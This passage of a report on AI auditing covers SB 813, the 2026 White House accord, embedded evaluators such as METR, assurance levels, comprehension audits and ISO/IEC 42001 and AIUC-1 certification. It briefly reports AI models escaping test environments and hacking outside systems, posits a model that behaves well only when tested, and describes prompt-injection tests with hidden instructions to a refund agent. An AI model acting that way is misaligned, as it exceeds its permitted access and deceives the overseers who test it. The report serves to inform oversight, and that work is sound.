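The legal protection was removed first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. Under the protection, if a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The protection would also have rewarded companies for not looking for dangers, since a company that never looked would be hard to accuse of causing harm on purpose.

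Fathom, the bill's sponsor, had proposed it to the legislature and hoped to become one of the certifiers. It estimated that only a handful of organisations would qualify. Under the draft, applicants would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the bill, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce, which found its terms too vague.

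The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025) warned that this version might still impose significant costs on the state's justice department, which would have had to choose the certifiers. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a bill built instead around a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission.

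By the summer, the plan was for the commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting state law and one for going well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would go through the state's normal rule-making procedure, with public comment and review by the courts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested giving the commission more support from existing staff, or having working groups draft the standards.

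The commission was still in the bill after the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026), where members asked only for the removal of "contingency language", apparently the clause that made the bill depend on AB 1405. By the final vote on 30 August, it was gone. Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the Government Operations Agency replaced it, with working groups as advisers. The agency will identify and consider existing standards rather than write new ones, as the commission would have done. The change addresses much of the Chamber's objection, though no legislator seems to have given that as the reason.

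Removing the legal protection improved the bill. Under the 2025 version, one private body would have written the test, graded it and issued a certificate that bound the courts. Under the signed law, the state decides who is qualified, the auditor assesses the system and a court decides how much weight to give the assessment. Removing the standards was a greater loss, because without a common standard two IVOs could examine the same model by different methods and reach different conclusions, and a buyer would have no simple way to compare them.

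### Regulatory markets and the fear of lenient verifiers

The 2025 version closely resembled "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have developed since 2019. They think governments are too slow and know too little to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. In their design, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the results.

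For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles. One private regulator could rely on simulations and another on sensors in every car. If the cars supervised by one regulator crashed too often, the government could suspend that regulator's licence.

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" among SB 813's certifiers, in which companies would choose whichever one demanded least of them. Hadfield and Clark say the government must regulate the regulators to prevent this. All regulators would have to meet the same targets, so a lenient one might win clients for a while but would lose its licence when its results turned out to be poor.

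This answer works well where the government can measure results quickly, as it can with car crashes, but much less well for catastrophic risks. Suppose the developers under a strict regulator have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those under a lenient one have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99⁵), and the lenient one 90% (0.98⁵). The government probably couldn't tell them apart before a catastrophe happened. It would have to judge them on other evidence, such as near misses or the results of secretly repeating a sample of their tests.

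SB 813 also left out the parts of the design that the answer depends on: a measurable target set by the state and a requirement that companies hire a certifier. Its only standard was "acceptable mitigation of risk". Certifiers would therefore have competed mainly to offer the easiest route to legal protection. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation after a model it certified caused significant harm, but the company would still have had legal protection against claims from people harmed before then.

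### Mandates first or auditors first

California's legislators tried to require audits before they tried to set qualifications for auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several bills, on frontier models, health care, automated decisions and companion chatbots, that at some stage included a requirement to hire an independent auditor. None of these requirements had become law by July 2026. The state's 2025 law on frontier developers, the model for much of the Illinois Act, passed only after legislators removed its yearly audit requirement.

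The committee's explanation is that nobody had settled who could audit, what standards they would use, or who would hold them to account. It draws on a letter from the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups, which called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But Fathom, which wanted the work, had also counted only a handful of organisations capable of doing it.

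More auditors alone would not be enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, has compared ways of assessing AI by how broad they are and how independent the assessor is, because different purposes call for different combinations. Illinois has mostly chosen a narrow compliance audit, which suits existing auditors but will miss dangers that a developer's framework overlooks.

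The clear advantage of Illinois's order is that auditors will have paying clients. California's IVOs may wait a long time for clients, since a developer that expects a bad result can decline to hire an IVO. The danger in Illinois is that the first audits will be superficial and later ones will copy them. New York City required audits without any check on the auditors, and this produced audits based on random test scores.

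The two laws could make up for each other's weaknesses. A developer that needs an Illinois audit could hire a California IVO to show that its auditor is competent, and California's agency must, where practicable, accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. But the timing is awkward because Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria are due, and California's registry may open a year later.

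A federal bill could combine the two approaches more directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would create a system of licensed IVOs. A federal centre would license the IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVOs would judge both whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The centre would receive the results, refer problems to the attorney general and revoke the licences of poor auditors. If Congress passed a bill like this, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal law instead of its own, provided the federal audits were at least as strict.

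### Britain starts with the profession

The British government has also begun with the auditors. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which covers audits and other outside checks. In it, the department weighed three ways to raise the quality of these checks: certifying or registering the individuals who do the work, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them.

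The department chose to start with individual auditors. It planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an AI auditor needs, as groundwork for a possible professional certificate. The group would also look at what information auditors need from the companies they examine. The department set aside £11 million for a fund to develop new methods of assurance. The roadmap does not require companies to be audited.

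Certifying individuals first makes sense while the technical standards are unsettled, because an accreditor has little to test a firm against without settled standards. It also addresses a problem that could arise under California's approach. If an IVO's three best engineers leave, the firm keeps its designation until the agency reacts, and the agency may learn of the change only from the next yearly report. A personal certificate moves with the engineer. But personal certificates don't stop a firm from pressuring its certified staff to please a client, so Britain would eventually need rules for firms as well.

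## Frontier AI developers: internal controls, board committees and embedded evaluators

Illinois's mandatory audits start in 2028, and California may not designate its first auditors until after that. Meanwhile, the largest AI developers have begun to arrange their own checks. In September 2026, six companies promised the US president that they would set up layers of controls and audits. By November, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These arrangements organize almost all audit, certification and risk management functions around a single firm, without a regulator's backing.

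### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The text fills about one page. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and AI firms should police themselves.

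The companies needed to regain some trust. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had got out of their test environments.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits:

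1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls are operating as intended.
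4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The layers resemble the three lines model, but the fit is loose:

| Layer in the accord | Nearest role in the three lines model | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line, with some of the second line's monitoring | Whether anyone challenges the staff who build a model before they release it |
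| Internal checking team | Second line or internal audit | Who hires, pays and can dismiss the team |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | An outside source of assurance, beyond the three lines | Who chooses the auditor, and for how long |
| Independent board committee | The board | Whether the committee can stop a release |

The internal checking team is the hardest to place. Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), companies should "empower" this team to ensure that the controls work "and that any issues are remediated". The team can remain independent of the people who make repairs if it only follows up on them, but if it designs the repairs, it will later be checking its own work. A company could also satisfy the accord with a team whose pay and promotion depend on the head of model development,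 as long as the board committee gets the team's reports.

Another weakness is that the internal team and the outside auditor both check only whether a control operates as intended, and a bad control can pass that check. Suppose a company stops a test whenever an AI agent contacts an address on a list of forbidden websites. The auditor tries 50 forbidden addresses, and the test stops 50 times. If an agent later breaks into a website that nobody thought to list, the control has still operated as intended. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX also did what its specification required.

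The board committee is the only one of the four layers that stands above the chief executive. OpenAI already had one. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent committee of directors with authority to delay a model's release over safety concerns. The committee did not prevent OpenAI's incidents of 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee can't act on a warning that executives have dismissed unless someone else brings it to the directors. A committee at Meta would face a further difficulty because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

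### What the accord leaves out

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right about what the text omits. A company could have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them, which the EU's Digital Services Act forbids for large platforms.

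The accord also sets no deadlines and no penalty for a company that does nothing. One of its stated aims is to give customers and the public confidence, but it doesn't require a company to publish what its auditor finds. Even New York City's hiring law, which is weakly enforced, has a yearly deadline, a duty to publish and a fine.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text as also allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as a finished achievement and credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

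A voluntary promise can still have some legal effect, because a company that falsely tells customers or investors it has all four layers may be liable for misleading them. But this risk also gives companies a reason to describe their layers vaguely, and the accord's wording makes that easy.

### The case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a co-author of the three-layer audit design for language models, had already argued for a stronger version of the accord's internal checking team. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2025), he proposes a team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and evaluates whether the company's risk management works. This team would be the third line in the three lines model and would cover dangerous AI capabilities as well as accounts and expenses.

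He first argues that frontier AI is hard to govern because dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and go unnoticed. Once a model is in use, its developer may struggle to prevent harm, and the model can spread quickly. The risks are also hard to assess, and developers did not seem to follow the risk governance practices used in other industries.

Internal audit can't solve most of these problems directly, but Schuett thinks it could find risk practices that don't work. Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers get the final version three days before launch, try a few hundred prompts and find nothing alarming, and the board receives a slide that reads "biological risk: passed". Nobody has lied, but an internal auditor who compared the slide with the test records could tell the board that the testers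 had wanted three weeks and that the result rules out much less than the slide suggests.

The second benefit Schuett expects is that the board would have a more accurate picture of the risks and of how well the company manages them. Directors otherwise get most of their information from the chief executive. The third benefit is that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers, so that employees have somewhere else to take a warning their manager has dismissed.

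Schuett also describes the limits of his proposal. Internal audit adds friction, and the delays matter to a company racing its rivals. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for example by deciding which of them get promoted. The benefits also depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. This last limit may be the most serious at AI developers. A bank can recruit auditors with twenty years' experience of credit models, but few people can judge whether a test for deceptive behaviour in an AI model is any good, and most of them already build or evaluate models. Schuett concludes that internal audit may not be enough but is an obvious first step. That seems right, since JPMorgan's internal auditors missed the problems in its London trading in 2012.

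### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Internal auditors work for the company they audit, and visiting auditors see mainly what the company shows them. Embedded evaluators are meant to avoid both problems. They are employed by another organisation but work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff.

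The most developed arrangement is with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

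METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The two have similar access, but METR has less power. A bank examiner has legal authority to demand documents, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR works under an agreement with Anthropic, and its only sanction is what it publishes. Access also doesn't guarantee a good examination, as the OCC's failure to follow up on JPMorgan's new risk model showed.

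METR published two results on 5 November that show the value of deep access and its main weakness. The first, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can control it. METR had a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had little basis for disagreeing, and a more timid one might not have reported the disagreement.

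The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was already speeding up the company's research. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

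METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is more than they learn from most audits. But they can't check METR's reasoning, and some might have weighed the evidence differently. As METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

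Anthropic has a legitimate reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous. The better remedy is to let someone with a public duty read the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing a summary. No US agency has a right to see METR's unredacted findings, whereas the European Commission receives platforms' audits in full.

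Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, and has itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also admits there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

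In October Anthropic added that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to withstand losing one client, but its evaluation unit may not be. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened those businesses could cost it more than Anthropic's fees.

### OpenAI's four assessors

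OpenAI has spread the work across more organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, announced agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

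The differences between the two companies' terms could matter a good deal. "Confidential information" is a broad category at a company that keeps most of its work secret, whereas Anthropic's list for its embedded METR staff is narrow, at least on paper. The METR assessment of 5 November shows the risk of a broad right to redact.

Agreed scopes let each assessor do what it does best, but a problem may go unnoticed if no assessor's scope covers all of it. Suppose Goodfire finds internal signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, while Apollo reports that the same model behaved well in its tests. Both findings could be accurate, but together they suggest that the model may have behaved well only because it was being tested. Someone has to be allowed to see both findings and draw that conclusion. At Anthropic, six people with broad access could do that.

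Delaying a report can be reasonable, for example if it describes a security hole that engineers can close in a week. An open-ended delay is more dangerous because findings about AI go out of date quickly. If a model is on sale for four months and the report on it appears after three, most customers will have decided without it. Setting a maximum delay, and stating in the report how long the company asked the assessor to wait, would limit this problem.

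METR is on both companies' lists, so it can compare practices at two competitors, as a bank supervisor does, and may notice when one is unusually lax. But it also needs continued access to both, and the rest of the world is coming to depend heavily on the judgement of one non-profit.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

All these arrangements depend on employees speaking frankly to outsiders. On 9 October 2026, about five weeks before it announced its embedded assessors, OpenAI disclosed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

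OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired give different accounts of the firings, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

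The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may have permission to talk to an evaluator but share something he shouldn't, or use an insecure route. A company may also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose message it dislikes. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without seeing the communications and the policies that OpenAI applied to them.

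The case affects outside checking regardless of who is right. Employees who read about it now know that contact with an evaluator can end in dismissal, and they may not know exactly what contact is allowed, so the safest course is to answer only the question asked. An embedded evaluator can read files, but it often learns which files to read from employees who mention problems in casual conversation. If they stop mentioning problems, the evaluator may never notice that it is missing information.

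Boeing's representatives did not tell the FAA about the slow test pilot because no rule required it. Employees of AI developers may instead keep quiet because they fear a rule forbids speaking. They also have narrower protection than Boeing's representatives, who may now contact the FAA directly. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or colleagues who can investigate, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

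Companies could fix part of this themselves. Before evaluators arrive, they could write down what staff may share with them and how. If a manager believes an employee has shared too much, the board committee or internal audit could judge the case, rather than the people whose project the evaluator was examining. Schuett's contact point for whistleblowers would also help, but only if employees believed it was independent of the executives.

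### Four levels of assurance

Companies can call almost any outside check an independent assessment, whether it involves a week of testing or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that auditors would use to state how much confidence their work supports. At higher levels, auditors have more access and accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them.

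| Level | What the auditor examines | Access it needs | What it could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, for a limited time | The system and information that the company supplies | Faults that tests can reveal, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | The company's risks as a whole, including governance and security | Months of deep access to non-public information, with staff interviews | Many gaps between what the company claims and what it does |
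| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | More than current methods can securely provide | Most errors that come from relying on the company's account |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Verification that works even if the company is trying to deceive | Any deception large enough to matter |

A developer might claim that it never uses a new model for its own research before testing it for dangerous capabilities. An AAL-1 auditor could repeat the tests on the model it receives, but would have to trust the company about when the research began. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the test dates with records of computing use and ask researchers when they first had the model. This would expose a careless company and probably many dishonest ones. A company determined to cheat could still run a second, secret model on computers unknown to the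 auditor, much as the breast-implant maker PIP hid its industrial silicone from its auditors. Only an AAL-4 auditor could confidently rule out a secret model.

Brundage and colleagues think that audits of frontier AI should begin at AAL-1, and that the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They considered AAL-1 the best existing practice in January 2026. The two higher levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible. Reaching them would require new methods, such as using AI to analyse information too sensitive for an auditor to read.

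On this scale, METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. The White House accord does not specify a level, and a company could meet its third layer with an AAL-1 audit of one model. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to cover risks that the accord does not, including theft of models or user data and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to do more of this work if companies accept the scale. That is a reason for someone other than the auditor to decide which level an audit has reached. Otherwise auditors could award themselves "AAL-2". The levels are still useful because they make overstated claims easier to spot. For example, an auditor who has spent two weeks testing one system can't plausibly claim to have ruled out deception by the company.

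### Auditing what staff understand

Even an auditor with full access needs employees who can explain what they have built, and AI is making it less certain that they can. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work, where leading means doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

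Their proposal, published in October 2026, is to audit the people responsible for a company's AI research. Independent auditors, preferably embedded in the company, would follow the research and identify important contributions, such as a new dataset, a finished experiment or a change in how the company trains its models. A contribution might consist of hundreds of runs by AI agents, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results would be accountable for all of it. The auditors would then question those people in a meeting like an oral thesis defence, where they could not use AI to help them answer.

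Bodkin and colleagues would require teams to understand some parts of their work more deeply than others. Suppose a team has changed the filter that removes unsuitable documents from the training data. They would need a deep understanding of the filter's design, how the code behaves and how they developed it, and good familiarity with the experiments that led them to adopt it. But they would not have to explain why the new model is better at chemistry, because nobody in the industry fully understands what causes such behaviour. No single person would have to know everything, as long as someone on the team could explain each important part.

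The auditors would grade the result. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that contribution until it had corrected the failure, and the company would have to hold any release that depended on the contribution until then. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams could appeal.

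Sampling keeps the cost down. If 10% of a company's contributions are ones that nobody understands, auditors who choose 20 contributions at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). With five, the chance is 41%. A small programme could therefore detect a widespread problem, though it would miss most individual failures. Auditors who concentrate on important work would be more likely to find the failures there, but could no longer estimate the overall rate this simply.

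Some evidence supports the underlying worry. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Bodkin and colleagues also studied leading open-source AI projects and found that the volume of code had risen while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, with far fewer on code from fleets of automated accounts. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing, and open-source projects may differ from the leading companies. But staff at those companies describe the same trend.

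The audit could prevent a basic failure, in which a person approves work that neither they nor any colleague has understood, so that human approval adds nothing to the AI's own judgement. But a contribution that passes the audit could still be unsafe. Boeing's engineers could have explained how MCAS worked, but they were wrong about how pilots would respond to it. The exemption for the causes of model behaviour also leaves out some of the most dangerous questions.

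The proposal also gives auditors unusual power. An internal auditor in the three lines model makes no management decisions, but here a failing grade stops a project. To reduce this conflict, the company commits to the consequences in advance, so the auditor judges only what the staff understand, much as a certifier judges whether a product still qualifies for its certificate. The commitment would be hardest to keep when a pause threatened a major release. If the company could end the embedded auditor's contract, the auditor would then need the backing of the board committee or of a law.

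## Private certification: ISO/IEC 42001 and the insurance-backed AIUC-1

Anthropic has evaluators working inside the company, but few other companies ever will. A firm that sells a customer-service agent to banks is more likely to buy a certificate from a private body and show it to its customers. Two such certificates, both voluntary, have opposite designs. Under ISO/IEC 42001, different organisations write the standard, advise the applicant, audit it and supervise the auditors. AIUC-1 comes from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which does most of these jobs itself and also arranges insurance.

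### The three-year cycle of ISO/IEC 42001

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, duties, records and reviews. Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all management systems, and, since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements it for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the clauses of both in a form for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

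The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, including the risk assessment, the AI policy and a "statement of applicability" that defines what the certificate will cover. In stage 2 they interview staff, watch them work and sample records to see whether the organisation follows its own policies. The applicant must correct any major fault before being certified. If the certifier can't verify the correction within six months, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor fault, the applicant only needs an acceptable plan to correct it.

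The certificate usually lasts three years. A company certified in March 2027 would have a smaller "surveillance" audit by March 2028, another in 2029 and a full audit before March 2030. Each surveillance audit covers complaints, changes and the company's internal audits.

These later checks are less strict than the first. Someone who did not take part in the audit has to decide whether to grant a certificate, but the audit leader, if satisfied, can keep it in force without a second review. The certifier also agrees the dates with the client in advance, though it may visit unannounced to investigate a complaint. The auditors of the breast-implant maker PIP never made an unannounced visit.

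### Why certifiers may not give advice

The supplement for AI addresses a concern about independence. National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers* reports that hundreds of British firms offer checks on AI, and that AI developers provide many of these services.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not sell its client consulting on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. Its auditors can point out that something could be better, but they can't recommend a specific solution or suggest what caused a fault. At the lender with the failing credit model, an auditor could report that nobody had tested the model on website applicants, although the lender's policy required it, but could not propose a new testing schedule.

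This wastes some knowledge, because an auditor who has visited twenty lenders may well know which schedule works. But the same auditor might return a year later and have to judge a schedule they designed. The rules also normally bar anyone who has consulted for a client from auditing it for two years afterward.

The separation deals with self-review much better than with money. The applicant still chooses its certifier and pays the bill.

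### Good procedures and a bad model

Suppose the developer of the credit model has 60 models and a policy of comparing each one's forecasts with actual results every year. If the auditors pick ten models at random, they have a five in six chance of missing the one that fails for website customers. If they pick it, they will mainly check that staff made the comparison and acted on the result. They also ask whether the company met its objectives, which the company chose itself. If its objective concerns average accuracy across all borrowers, a model that is accurate for branch customers but poor for website customers might meet it.

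The auditors may not see the model's source code, because an applicant can declare code or raw data too sensitive to share. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the certifier and the applicant agree on access.

The certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, and the client may not put the certifier's mark on a product. A buyer who sees only a logo on the company's website could easily assume that its products are certified.

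One remedy is to certify the organisation and the product together. An international group of specialists in law, engineering, auditing and standards recommended this in a 2024 report, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024). The group thought joint certificates would be especially useful for fast-changing technology such as generative AI, and wanted governments, rather than standards committees, to decide which social goals they should serve. The EU's notified bodies will carry out a similar joint certification for some high-risk systems.

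### Who does what in AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is for AI agents, such as those that issue refunds or change a customer's address. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | International committees | AIUC, with advice from a consortium of companies' security chiefs |
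| Approve the auditors | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Help the applicant prepare | The applicant's staff or a separate consultant | AIUC |
| Test the product | Nobody, as part of this certificate | AIUC |
| Audit policies and records | The certifier's auditors | An approved firm, such as Schellman |
| Issue the certificate | Other staff at the certifier | AIUC |
| Insure the product | Nobody, as part of this certificate | A licensed insurer, under a policy AIUC designs and prices |
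| Pay for the audit | The applicant | The applicant |

Schellman was the first auditing firm that AIUC approved. Its *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that takes most applicants four to eight weeks. AIUC's team looks for gaps in the applicant's controls and helps to close them by updating policies and working on the technical implementation. The team then tests the agent with realistic attacks, and finally Schellman audits the evidence.

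An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not take part in the second step. AIUC-1 has a similar ban for its auditors, according to a consultant's listing on AWS Marketplace (2026), but the ban evidently doesn't extend to AIUC. AIUC therefore helps to repair the controls, tests them and issues the certificate. Schellman is right to stress that it gives no advice, but it joins the process after AIUC has done much of the work.

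In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too high. He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents and which to submit. For example, a vendor could certify an agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that issues refunds.

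### The quarterly tests

AIUC-1's main advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 is that testers try to make the product fail. In one common attack, prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a tester might send an AI agent that handles refunds an email with the hidden sentence "approve this claim in full" and see what the agent does.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but the vendor must have the agent tested at least every three months to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells a certified customer-service agent. The requirements in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* include quarterly third-party tests for harmful outputs, such as offensive content, deception or high-risk advice, and for answers outside the agent's intended scope. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. If a vendor replaces the language model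 behind its agent in February, a quarterly test should cover the new version by May, whereas a yearly audit might not cover it until the following January.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports more than 5,000 test scenarios but warns that many are variants of the same attack, so the total shows little about whether the tests suit a particular agent. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, also found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails a quarterly test. This is a serious gap because a buyer can't tell whether failure leads to suspension, a repair deadline or just another attempt. Zeltser sensibly advises buyers to ask for the latest test results as well as the certificate.

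### The accountants' offering and the uptake so far

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, which governs SOC 2, an examination in which an outside accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security. Desai, who runs Schellman, says the new offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly tests. For a payroll agent, the SOC 2 examination would cover who can get into the vendor's servers, and the AIUC-1 tests would cover whether a malicious email could trick the agent into sending out payslips.

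AICPA and AIUC call their joint assessment the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The accountant's half is more independent than AIUC's. SOC 2 firms compete for repeat business, and some have promised clients a "fast and easy" examination. Zeltser thinks AIUC-1 could share this weakness.

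The market for AIUC-1 certification is still young enough that nearly every new holder can claim to be first in its category. The voice-software company ElevenLabs was the first to earn the certificate. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that it was the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory firms. KPMG has presented itself as the first Big Four firm with a certified AI capability. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November the accounting-software company became, by its own account, the first certified "agentic financial operations platform".

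AIUC gives better figures for its advisers than for its customers. Its consortium had more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies when Schellman announced its role, and more than 250 from the longer Fortune 1000 list by the time of KPMG's announcement. These leaders advise on the standard, but their employers don't necessarily hold the certificate.

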